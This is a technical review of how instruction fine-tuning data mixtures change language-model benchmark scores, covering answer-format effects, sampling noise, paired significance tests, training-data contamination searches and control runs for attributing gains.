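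Several of the large changes look like effects of answer format. The model trained on SuperNI scored 4.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, far below guessing, so it had probably stopped giving answers the scorer could parse. SuperNI's short training answers can't be the whole reason, because Flan V2's are even shorter and left the score intact. TyDi QA measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a long answer scores badly even if it contains the right words. The three datasets with the longest responses all lowered that score, to between 23.5 and 33.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of its ability in other languages, but longer answers explain the fall at least as well.

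The rise in GSM8K from 14.5 to 40.0 after fine-tuning on CoT probably comes from practice at the task, since CoT consists of problems with step-by-step explanations. Changes of a few points on GSM8K could be sampling noise. Every score in that column is a multiple of 0.5, which fits a sample of 200 questions, and a score of 15% on a sample that size has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca have the same number of examples and instructions of almost the same length, but GPT-4 wrote the answers in GPT4-Alpaca. Training on GPT4-Alpaca instead of Alpaca nearly tripled the AlpacaEval win rate but raised the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by only 1.9 points. Across all the fine-tuned 13B models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers.

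The mixture raised MMLU scores less for larger base models: by 13.3 points for the 7B model, 7.0 for 13B, 3.1 for 30B and 0.5 for 65B. The smallest model started at 31.5, not far above the 25 expected from guessing, and may have had the most to gain from learning to answer with a letter. The largest may also have already known most of the facts in the mixture.

### Ten datasets on many base models

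A comparison on one model can't show whether a dataset's effect is general. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, pretrained mainly in English, Chinese or Japanese. They cut each of ten English datasets to 1,000 examples, which removes the size differences that complicate the earlier study. They planned 1,070 runs, including variations in method and amount of data. They report results mainly for ten of the models, on 12 benchmarks and usually without solved examples in the prompt.

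Alpaca helped on most benchmarks, as did UltraChat, a collection of conversations between two copies of ChatGPT. Mathematics data helped most on mathematics, while Magicoder, a set of programming instructions, helped on code and on a wider range of other tasks. LIMA added little, despite its careful selection. Data from FLAN lowered most scores. The exception was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where the score probably rose because FLAN includes that dataset and the model had practised the task.

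The harm from FLAN seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which Flan V2 gave the best MMLU score and a small gain on GSM8K. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since a prompt can change a score without any change in the model. Wang and colleagues put eight worked solutions in every GSM8K prompt, so even a model trained on very short answers could imitate them and show its working. Without them, such a model is likely to give only a number. Wang and colleagues also trained on 100,000 examples, compared with 1,000 in the later study.

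#### Perplexity and similarity

The best predictor of a dataset's benefit was its perplexity under the starting model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(L)

Datasets with lower perplexity, meaning text to which the base model already assigned high probability, generally led to larger gains. Perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 1.1 if it gives every token a probability of 0.9. Xie and colleagues similarly found that a model did better on GSM8K after training on its own correct solutions than after training on the dataset's solutions.

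Similarity between the training data and the benchmark was a much weaker predictor. Harada and colleagues measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares the numerical representations of words in two texts, and found no statistically significant correlation with the average gain (0.112). But mathematics data did help most on mathematics. BERTScore probably misses what matters here, since two texts on the same topic can require quite different kinds of answer.

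The finding about perplexity also needs some caution because it comes from only ten datasets, three of which were parts of FLAN. If FLAN's terse answers have high perplexity, as seems likely for isolated names and dates, the correlation may partly reflect the harm from training on terse answers. A more direct test would be to rewrite the same answers in more and less likely wording and train on each version.

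#### Middle layers, sample size and language

Fine-tuning changed the weights most in the upper layers, but the size of the change there was only weakly related to the accuracy gain. Weight change correlated most strongly with accuracy about 60% of the way from input to output. From that depth onward, the representations of the training prompts also varied along more independent directions than before fine-tuning. These are correlations, and a dataset that helps for some other reason may also change the middle layers more. Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which trained only the middle layers, is stronger evidence that these layers matter.

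Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples did not consistently improve scores. English-only training also raised scores on Chinese and Japanese versions of MMLU, and models that gained more in English gained more in the other two languages. The Chinese test includes questions on Chinese law and traditional medicine, and a thousand general English instructions are unlikely to teach a model much about either. The gains more plausibly came from making better use of existing knowledge or from giving answers in a better form.

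### Transfer that works in one direction

Harada and colleagues' datasets differ in subject, author and style at once. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, reduced these differences by having GPT-5-mini generate eight kinds of task from the same 110 papers on motor control and its disorders. The tasks included definitions, multiple-choice questions, causal explanations, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Each run trained a model on 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen task types, and tested it on a type absent from the training data. The main starting models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, were already instruction-tuned. The project's 751 runs included some on smaller Qwen3 models and on a second set of papers.

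For each target task T, they fitted a simple sum:

accuracy on T = μ_T + Σ β(S→T)

The sum runs over the task types S in the training mixture, β(S→T) is the effect of including S, and μ_T is a constant. They then subtracted the average β for each target, so an effect of +5 means S is 5 points better for that target than an average task type.

Training Qwen3-32B on definitions raised its score on multi-hop questions by 5.27 points, but training it on multi-hop questions lowered its score on definitions by 1.24. The effects in the two directions differed reliably in 14 of the 28 task pairs on Qwen3-32B and 13 on Mistral, and they clearly had opposite signs in three pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral. Training on critiques did the most harm, lowering scores on multi-hop questions by 9.72 points on Qwen3-32B and 9.55 on Mistral.

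The common finding that training on more tasks gives better scores doesn't mean that every task helps. Suppose three task types add 6, 4 and −7 points. Accuracy then rises by an average of one point per type, but the best mixture leaves out the third. In Siboni and Rostami's runs with Qwen3-32B, which task types were included explained 77% of the variation in accuracy, and how many were included explained 11%.

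On that model, training on all seven other types raised multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%. Leaving out critiques and two other types raised it to 34%. Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions for eight such changes before training, and their average error was 2.31 points, compared with 6.20 for predicting no change. Choosing the types whose text most resembled the target worked worse in all four tests on multi-hop questions and critiques in the motor-control papers. However, the selected mixtures lowered accuracy on the remaining tasks by an average of 2.4 points.

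Some of this transfer probably comes from the form of the answers. An open-ended answer counted as correct if its numerical representation was close enough to that of GPT-5-mini's reference answer, so phrasing and length affected the result. When Siboni and Rostami considered only one-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained, but two others vanished or reversed. Training on critiques also harmed performance on multi-hop questions by a similar amount in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A loss of reasoning ability would probably vary more with model size, so critiques may mainly have taught the models a way of answering that suits multi-hop questions badly. Mixtures with fewer types also contained more examples of each type, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having more examples from the effect of which types were chosen.

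### When the mixture makes no difference

In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 68.5 before fine-tuning and between 70.8 and 71.2 afterwards, a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 points. The training data mixed general instructions with moral-value data, which consist of scenarios with a moral judgement or rating. The gain was about the same at every mixing ratio, including with either kind of data alone, which is surprising given Siboni and Rostami's results.

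This shows that the gain on these ten tests did not depend on anything found only in the general data. It is unclear whether the instruction format caused the gain, because no run used the same material without instructions. Both kinds of data might have given the model practice at short questions with a fixed set of answers, like those in the tests of knowledge and common sense that make up the average. Gains and losses on individual tests can also cancel out in the average. With only one run per ratio, the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

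A second test in the same study did show a large difference between models trained with and without general data. It asked models to state their agreement with a value in a fixed output format, and then to choose an action. The base model and the model trained only on moral-value data didn't produce the required format, so the researchers couldn't score them. Every model trained on a mixture that included general data could do the task, with scores between 0.838 and 0.852. The general data therefore taught the models something useful that the average of ten tests didn't measure.

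### When instruction tuning lowers scores

#### Facts borrowed from the training data

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several base models, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. GPT-4 rated the answers for factuality, helpfulness and other qualities. LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual and helpful answers than full fine-tuning on a dataset 326 times as large. LoRA changed the model's predictions mainly at the start of each sentence, while full fine-tuning changed them throughout.

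Human experts then marked false or unhelpful phrases and looked for their origin in the training data. They traced 87% of these phrases from the fully fine-tuned models to training examples about a related idea, compared with 13.9% for LoRA. When asked for the longest and shortest words in English, one model borrowed from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Shortening the LIMA responses before training made the answers more factual but less detailed, so some errors probably came from imitating long answers without the knowledge needed to write them accurately.

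Ghosh and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning degrades knowledge. Their evidence for borrowed facts is good, but their comparison with LoRA may be unfair to full fine-tuning. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, five times the rate that Harada and colleagues chose for full fine-tuning after preliminary tests. In Harada and colleagues' runs the two methods scored similarly, with full fine-tuning better at mathematics and LoRA slightly better at open-ended questions. Much of the harm may therefore be overfitting, which LoRA limits by restricting how the weights can change. A model can also choose the correct letter more often on MMLU, as most of Wang and colleagues' models did, and still invent facts in long answers.

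#### Halfway between base and instruction-tuned

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, weakened the effect of instruction tuning without retraining. They averaged the weights of each of 18 base models with those of its developer's instruction-tuned version, giving the tuned version a share λ. They tested nine values of λ from 0 to 1 on 21 language tasks, with solved examples in the prompt.

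Every pair scored best at some λ below 1, and in 17 of the 18 pairs an intermediate model beat both originals. Llama-3 8B scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 after instruction tuning and 61.9 halfway between. However, the halfway model's AlpacaEval win rate was 15.8 points lower than the instruction-tuned version's. The trade-off was much better for Llama-3.3 70B, which gained 1.4 points on the language tasks and lost 0.9 on AlpacaEval.

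The pattern looks like the overadaptation that Hao and colleagues described, because the base model would have been best if instruction tuning had only done harm on these tasks. The reported gains are somewhat too high because İrsoy and colleagues chose the best of nine values on the same tasks they report. Most of these developers also used reinforcement learning, so instruction data may not account for the whole effect. Exactly half of the fully tuned models scored below their base versions.

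#### Instruction adapters that don't follow instructions better

*Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (Zou, 2026) reports a more extreme mismatch. Zou trained adapters (the matrices LoRA adds to a model) on either instruction data or numerical reasoning. In the main example, the instruction adapter raised accuracy on a numerical benchmark from 13.3% to 63.2%, while the numerical adapter reached 30.9%. The instruction adapter also lowered the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction, from 25.0% to 14.3%.

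These IFEval scores fit a test of only 28 prompts, with the model passing seven before training and four after. A difference of three prompts could easily be chance. The starting score is also far below the 87.4 that *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, gives for Qwen 3 8B, the model Zou seems to have used. The settings differ, but a gap this large suggests that something in Zou's prompt or scoring hid most of the model's ability. The numerical gain may have a similar explanation, since an adapter that makes the final number easier to find would raise the score without improving the arithmetic.

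Zou repeated the comparison on other models and settings, and summarised each as the numerical gain minus the IFEval gain. This difference was positive in all but one setting. But it can be positive even when IFEval improves, if the numerical gain is larger, so it can't show how often instruction following got worse. IFBench, a newer test of the same kind, is better evidence. Three models all lost points on it (1.0, 2.7 and 2.0), though each loss is small enough to be chance. All three improved on FollowBench, which defines instruction following differently.

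### Likely causes, and the role of the starting model

The table gives the main gains and losses. Where an entry compares two kinds of training, it says so.

| Training data | Starting model | What rose | What fell | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNI | LLaMA-13B, base | MMLU, 42.3 to 49.7 | BIG-Bench Hard, 39.3 to 4.5 | Answer format for the fall; format or task practice for the rise |
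| CoT | LLaMA-13B, base | GSM8K, 14.5 to 40.0 | HumanEval, 28.6 to 23.7 | Task practice for the rise; forgetting or format for the fall |
| 1,000 FLAN examples | Ten base models | Natural Questions | Most other benchmarks | Task practice for the rise; very short answers for the fall |
| Critiques, compared with an average task type | Qwen3-32B, instruction-tuned | – | Multi-hop questions, by 9.7 points | Probably answer format |
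| Moral values only | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, base | Average of ten tests, 68.5 to about 71 | – | Format or practice that general data also provide |
| Large general datasets, full fine-tuning compared with LoRA | LLaMA-2, base | – | Factuality and usefulness | Overfitting |
| Developers' full post-training, compared with half strength | Llama-3 8B, base | AlpacaEval, by 15.8 points | 21 language tasks, 61.9 to 58.3 | Moving too far from the base model |
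| Instruction adapter | Qwen3-8B, apparently instruction-tuned | Numerical benchmark, 13.3% to 63.2% | IFEval, 25.0% to 14.3% | Answer format for the rise; possibly chance for the fall |

Starting from an instruction-tuned model doesn't rule out an answer-format effect. Qwen3-32B could already answer questions and stop, but it had not learned to phrase its answers like GPT-5-mini, and Siboni and Rostami's scorer gave higher scores to answers phrased that way. A format effect is less likely only if the model already answers in the form that scores well on the particular benchmark.

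### What a current collection contains

Most of these datasets date from 2023 or earlier. Current collections are larger, and their makers often choose examples to train particular abilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives a partial breakdown of the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's instruct version. Of about 2.1 million examples, 302,406 are user conversations, 227,579 cover software tool use and 186,345 are Python problems. Another 136,833 train "precise" instruction following, the kind of ability that IFEval tests. If a team added 10,000 random examples from this collection to its own fine-tune, about 650 would be of this instruction-following type. A higher IFEval score could then come from practice on the task, even though the team had added only "general" data.

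The Olmo 3 developers also varied the data mixture in the stage that trains the base model to handle long documents. In an early test, a mixture with 66% long documents lowered the average on general benchmarks by 2.5 points, while one with 34% lowered it by only 0.8. The rest of each mixture was replayed from the previous training stage, and made up a much larger share than the 1 to 5% replay that Bethune and colleagues tried.

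Olmo 3 has a version that reasons at length before answering, and the second stage of its post-training uses pairs of better and worse answers. This stage raised scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge chooses which answer it prefers, but lowered them on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model obeyed instructions. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 69.1% to 78.6% and the IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 43.9% to 50.6% and the IFEval score fell from 77.9 to 75.9. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern, because when the developers repeated their evaluations, the standard deviation was about 1.2 points for an AlpacaEval test and 0.9 for IFEval.

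## Checking the measurement before explaining the gain

Several of the gains and losses in these comparisons probably came from answers the scorer couldn't parse, or from chance, so it makes sense to rule those out before asking what fine-tuning did to the model. The easiest check uses only a table of scores. Others require the saved answers or another run of the benchmark, and searching for leaked test items requires the training data.

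### Break up the average

Suppose a fine-tune raises IFEval by 23 points and lowers five other benchmarks by one point each. The average of the six rises by (23 − 5)/6 = 3.0 points, although the model got slightly worse on every benchmark except the one that tests following checkable instructions.

*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. It compares ways of choosing 25,000 training examples from a pool of 309 instruction tasks. The table shows three of these methods on the base model Qwen2-7B. SMART is an earlier method that selects varied examples, and TaskMixPGM is the paper's own method.

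| Benchmark | Random choice | SMART | TaskMixPGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 49.09 | 50.92 | 52.02 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 46.03 | 44.91 | 47.01 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.88 | 31.96 | 33.41 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 41.57 | 41.37 | 42.51 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 18.81 | 17.82 | 20.96 |
| IFEval | 32.85 | 40.29 | 39.09 |
| Average | 36.71 | 37.88 | 39.17 |
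| Average without IFEval | 37.48 | 37.40 | 39.18 |

SMART beats random choice by 1.17 points on the full average but trails it by 0.08 points when IFEval is excluded. TaskMixPGM still leads by 1.7 points without IFEval, so its advantage is broader.

SMART's lead on IFEval may come from practice on similar instructions. The pool includes data from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training that includes 29,980 examples generated around IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction. If SMART picked more of these than random choice did, its model had more practice for the test. But the lead isn't stable, since on Qwen3.5-9B, with the same number of examples, SMART scored two points below random choice on IFEval.

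Benchmarks with large score changes also dominate an average. In *Tulu 3*, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average over 12 evaluations from 72.6 to 76.2. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose by 23.3 points, which accounts for 1.9 points of the 3.6-point gain in the average.

### Separate readable answers from correct ones

A benchmark score is the share of answers the scorer can read multiplied by the accuracy among those answers, so a team should check the two separately. In a hypothetical case, the scorer can read 80% of the starting model's answers, and 68.75% of those are correct, for a score of 55%. After fine-tuning, it can read 98% of the answers, and 66.3% of those are correct, for a score of 65%. The score rose by ten points because the scorer could read more answers, even though accuracy among readable answers fell.

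The fall doesn't prove that the model got worse, because the two accuracies cover different questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, the starting model gave 800 readable answers, 550 of them correct, and the fine-tuned model gave 980, about 650 of them correct. If the fine-tuned model still gets 550 of the original 800 right, it must have got about 100 of the 180 newly readable ones right, or about 56%. In that case, accuracy fell because the added questions were harder. They may well be, since a difficult problem can lead to a long answer that rambles or reaches the length limit.

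A fairer comparison uses only the questions to which both models gave readable answers. Someone should also read a sample of the unreadable answers it leaves out. If none of the starting model's 200 unreadable answers contains the right solution, its true accuracy is 55%, and fine-tuning clearly improved it. If all of them do, its true accuracy is 75%, and fine-tuning made it worse.

An implausibly low score often suggests that the model's answers could not be parsed. *Tulu 3* reports that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scores 34.2 on DROP, a test of counting and arithmetic about a passage, while the 7-billion-parameter version scores 54.4. The paper attributes many of the lowest scores in its tables to models that missed the required answer format or made other repetitive errors.

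The scoring program can also create a difference between models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) scored the same MATH500 answers with two programs. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B was 10.8 points behind its base version with one program (78.0 against 88.8), but only 0.8 behind with the other, Math-Verify (84.4 against 85.2). Neither program was reliable. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a different command to write the fraction, and both programs rejected "C" where the reference answer was "(C)".

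On multiple-choice questions, a base model may write a wrong option first and then explain why it is wrong, as a textbook might. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, warns that a scorer that reads only the first letter will record the wrong option as the model's answer.

### Give the starting model a fair test

A weak prompt for the starting model makes any fine-tune look good. Using the same prompt for both models doesn't solve the problem, because the best prompt can differ. An instruction-tuned model uses a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) found that such models lose accuracy without the template, while some base models may do better with the bare question. It also found that too low a limit on answer length cuts off long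 solutions, and that changing the temperature, which sets how random the sampling is, could move scores on small tests by up to 15 points.

The team should test each model with the prompt, template, worked examples and sampling settings that work best for it. They should choose these using questions outside the test set, and spend as much effort on the starting model as on the fine-tuned one. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), a review of language models for graph data, gives similar advice about simple baselines.

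Munjal and colleagues show how much the prompt can matter. They compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with eight. Each score is the percentage of questions a model answered correctly at least once in 20 attempts.

| Model | Tuned, no examples | Base, no examples | Tuned, eight examples | Base, eight examples |
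|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 61.86 | 56.71 | 81.27 | 73.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.02 | 97.72 | 97.42 | 96.21 |
| Llama3-70B | 58.15 | 90.82 | 91.51 | 95.37 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.63 | 98.86 | 95.83 | 97.88 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base model scored higher than the fine-tuned model in seven of the eight pairs, by up to 32.67 points. With eight examples, each scored higher in four pairs, and the base model never led by more than 3.86 points.

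This doesn't show that the base models reason better. Munjal and colleagues made each base model start its 20 answers with different tokens, but sampled from the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which produces nearly the same answer every time. The tuned models therefore had little more than one real attempt, compared with 20 for the base models. They also had to write their answers in a strict data format, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers. The most useful comparison is between two scores for the tuned Llama3-70B, which rose from 58.15 to 91.51 with a different prompt and no training, a larger gain than most fine-tunes achieve.

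Altered questions lowered the tuned models' scores too. Math-Perturb Hard consists of 279 competition problems rewritten so that the familiar solution no longer works. The tuned Llama3-70B scored 59.8 on MATH500 and 22.2 on the altered problems, and Kimi-K2 scored 94.2 and 76.3. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign of limited generalisation. But they don't report base models' scores on the altered problems, and those problems may be harder, so the drops are weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning. The size of a drop also depends on which of two scoring programs is used. Qwen3-14B lost 38 points with one and 16 with the other.

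#### Reasoning gains that shrank

In 2025 several groups reported large improvements in mathematical reasoning from reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many of these models under one standard set-up. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on competition mathematics. In the retest, the starting model solved 28.7% of the 2024 AIME problems and the three Open-RS models solved between 28.9% and 31.3%, but none of these improvements was statistically significant.

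Some gains remained even when the baseline was properly tested. DeepScaleR, another model trained with reinforcement learning, reached 37.0% from the same starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from stronger models also did well. OpenThinker, which started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 77.1 to 88.3 on MATH500 and from 7.3 to 26.0 on the 2025 AIME.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement-learning papers and found that most reported a starting score well below other published measurements. In one of these papers, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points from a start of about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same starting model, which would reduce the gain to about six points.

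A reader of the team's forum post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, objected that a better set-up might have raised the trained model's score as well. The team agreed that all models should ideally go through the same test, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models weren't public. The objection is right about the size of the gain, which nobody can know until both models have been tested in the same way. But a gain that a better prompt could also produce is still weak evidence of new reasoning ability, which was the team's narrower point.

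Using many prompts makes a result depend less on a lucky one. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) averages each result over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. It also measures the benefit of step-by-step reasoning against two baselines. In the first, the prompt asks for only the final answer. In the second, the researchers write the opening of the answer and stop the model after 16 tokens, so that it can't reason at length unasked. Preventing this is also useful when comparing two models if only one has learned to write out its steps without being asked.

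### Test whether the gain could be chance

#### The same questions, compared in pairs

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 520 of 1,000 questions correctly and the starting model 500. Treating the scores as two separate samples gives a difference of 0.9 standard errors, which is weak evidence. But both models answered the same questions, and a paired test makes use of that. It ignores the questions on which both were right or both were wrong, and counts the b questions that only the fine-tuned model got right and the c questions that only the starting model got right:

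z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If fine-tuning made no real difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to count for or against it, and z would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time.

| Improved (b) | Worsened (c) | Net gain | z | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 2.0 | about 5% |
| 150 | 130 | 20 | 1.2 | about 23% |

The score rises by two points in both cases, but the evidence is weaker in the second because many more answers changed in both directions. When b + c is small, it is safer to use an exact binomial test, which treats each changed answer as a coin toss. Even if Zou's loss of three IFEval prompts came from three that got worse and none that got better, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided a quarter of the time.

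*Big Claims, Small Margins* points out that a result that could be due to chance doesn't show that the models are equally good. In the second row, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −1.3 to +5.3 points, so a real improvement of five points is still possible.

Testing each benchmark separately also raises the risk of a false positive. If fine-tuning changed nothing and the tests were independent, at least one of six benchmarks would still pass a 5% significance test 26% of the time. A single standout result therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second measurement.

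#### Repeated answers and repeated training

Models that sample their answers also score differently from run to run. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across runs, with the largest on contests of 30 or 40 problems. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests. The paired comparison then uses the difference between the two models' average scores on each question. More runs reduce the noise from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

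A paired test compares two particular models. To claim that a training recipe is better, a team must also train each model several times with different random seeds. If the scores from the two recipes have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over k runs each, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

√(s₁²/k + s₂²/k)

If scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs and each recipe is run three times, the standard error of the difference between two recipes' mean scores is 0.82 points. A two-point gain is therefore 2.4 standard errors. That would normally be convincing, but three runs per recipe give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which raises the usual threshold from about 2 standard errors to 2.8.

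Variation between training runs is easy to confuse with the uncertainty from a limited number of questions. Chanda and colleagues trained every model three times, and the caption of one table describes its ± values as standard deviations over those runs. But the values look like standard errors from the choice of questions. For an accuracy of 26.26% on GPQA's 1,192 questions, that standard error is √(0.2626 × 0.7374 / 1,192), or 1.27 points, and the table gives 1.28. Several other entries match about as closely, so the table probably doesn't show how much the training runs differed.

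### Search the training data for test items

A gain that passes these checks may still come from leaked questions. Dates can rule out some leaks, because a dataset frozen in 2021 can't contain questions written in 2023. Otherwise the team has to search for leaks, and the three main methods find different things.

#### Matching runs of words

The usual method looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that appear in both a training example and a test question. *Tulu 3* uses runs of eight tokens. It counts a test question as matched if shared runs cover more than half of the question's tokens, and a training dataset as contaminated if it matches more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark.

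The 2% rule screens out badly contaminated datasets, but those that pass may still contain test questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a dataset with 26 of them would pass. If the starting model solves half of those and the fine-tuned model has memorised them all, the score rises by about one point. Several passing datasets could together add more. A team that wants to explain a gain of a point or two should therefore also remove individual matches.

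Matching also produces false alarms. Chanda and colleagues searched about six million examples and found no exact copies of test questions, but 275 of the 1,324 hardest MATH problems (20.8%) shared a run of 13 tokens with some training example. Such a run may be a common formula or a stock phrase, so someone has to read the matches before calling them leaks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a scoring method that reduces this problem by giving rare runs more weight and requiring a closer match for short questions.

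The K2-Horizon developers found the highest contamination in their reasoning data for fine-tuning, at 0.026% of documents. Even at that low rate, a million examples would include 260 contaminated documents, enough to cover a large part of a small benchmark. The share of test questions with a match in the training data is therefore more informative than the share of training documents with a match in the test.

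#### Fuzzy matching

A search for exact runs of words can miss a question if a few words have been changed. If someone changes the 7th and 14th words of a 20-word question, no run of eight words still matches. Fuzzy matching measures how much two texts overlap, often with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pieces they share by the number of distinct pieces across both. If the pieces are single words and all 20 are different, replacing two with new words leaves 18 shared words out of 22, a similarity of 0.82. With a typical threshold of 0.8, the search would still find the question. Replacing a third word lowers the similarity to 0.74, and the search would miss it.

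#### Matching by meaning

A translated or completely reworded test question may share almost no words with the original. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a large collection of translated training text, notes that translated test questions can escape a text search and still inflate scores. To find such cases, researchers turn each text into an embedding and look for pairs of embeddings that point in nearly the same direction.

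Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did this for all the post-training data of Olmo 3 and 1% of its pretraining data. Similar embeddings often indicate only a shared topic, so they had a language model judge whether learning the training example would be enough to solve the test question. Only 60 to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 counted as duplicates by this test. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming site Codeforces. The judge missed up to 30% of one kind of duplicate that the researchers had labelled by hand.

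Standard filters would have caught few of these duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of those for Codeforces, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.6%. Simple searches are still necessary, because the same team found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

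#### What a match does and doesn't explain

Training on reworded copies of some benchmark questions can raise scores on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the MuSR questions, and accuracy on the untouched half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. In a more realistic test, they took 10,000 general instruction examples and replaced 500 with reworded MuSR questions. Compared with clean data, this raised accuracy on the untouched half by 10 to 11 points in three base models. Even this test may include too many duplicates, because it used four for each question in the reworded half, a rate estimated from Python exercises, which are much more common.

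These gains on untouched questions come from a form of task practice, and deleting matched questions from the test won't remove them. Training on non-duplicates with the most similar embeddings barely changed the MuSR score, so a shared topic wasn't enough to raise it. The paper recommends reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one, since a gain on only one of them suggests narrow practice. Its own related test for MuSR was too hard to be informative, because the model scored close to chance both before and after training. In the Python experiment, training on reworded MBPP problems also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3 to 67.0, so some of what the model learned was more general.

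Finding matches doesn't prove that they caused a gain either. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) searched Alpaca's training data for examples of 16 tasks. It found eight examples of a film-review task, on which Alpaca beat the original LLaMA by 14.6 points, but none of a question-answering task on which Alpaca gained 24.2 points. It also warns that failing to find examples doesn't show there were none. *MultiSynt/MT* trained models with and without the matching documents, and neither version had a consistent advantage.

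The starting model may have seen the test questions too, and outsiders usually can't check. In *Position*, a paper calling for disclosure, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that only 9 of 30 models had public information about overlap between training and test data. Comparing two fine-tunes of the same starting model removes some of this uncertainty because both begin with the same exposure, but one may still bring out memorised answers more readily than the other.

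## Control runs that divide a gain among its causes

Suppose a model fine-tuned on a mixture of target and general data still beats its starting model after the team has checked the scoring, the statistics and the training data. The gain could come from the target data, the general data, the combination of the two, or learning the benchmark's answer format. To separate these causes, the team has to train more models from the same starting model on different data.

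### Which runs to make

Four fine-tunes cover the main possibilities: target data only, general data only (the generic-data control), both, and general data plus a few examples in the benchmark's format. Together with the starting model's score, their scores allow five useful comparisons.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| General only, minus starting model | Everything the general data teach by themselves, including answer format and task practice |
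| Target only, minus starting model | What the target data teach, less any harm from overfitting or forgetting |
| Both, minus target only | What general data add when the target data are already there, including any regularisation effect |
| Both, minus general only | What target data add when the general data are already there |
| General plus format examples, minus general only | Familiarity with the benchmark's format |

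Another run can replace the general data with embedding noise or a weight penalty. If it scores as well as the run that included the general data, the gain doesn't depend on anything those data contain.

These differences mean little if the runs also differ in other ways, and the amount of training is the hardest to match. Suppose the target and general data have 2 million tokens each, and the mixed run makes three passes over both, or 12 million tokens in all. A target-only run with three passes takes half as many steps, while one with the same number of steps makes six passes over the target data and may overfit. No target-only run can match both passes and steps, so the team should do one run of each length. If the mixture beats the short run but not the long one, the extra steps are enough to explain the gain. If it beats the long run but not the short one, stopping earlier would have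 worked as well as adding general data.

The best learning rate can also differ between runs, so each run needs its own search over the same number of settings. If the scores of equally good settings vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of eight will be about 1.4 points above the average by chance.

The responses in both datasets should also come from the same source. Otherwise, the source could account for some of the difference in results, and its effect can be large, as Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca showed.

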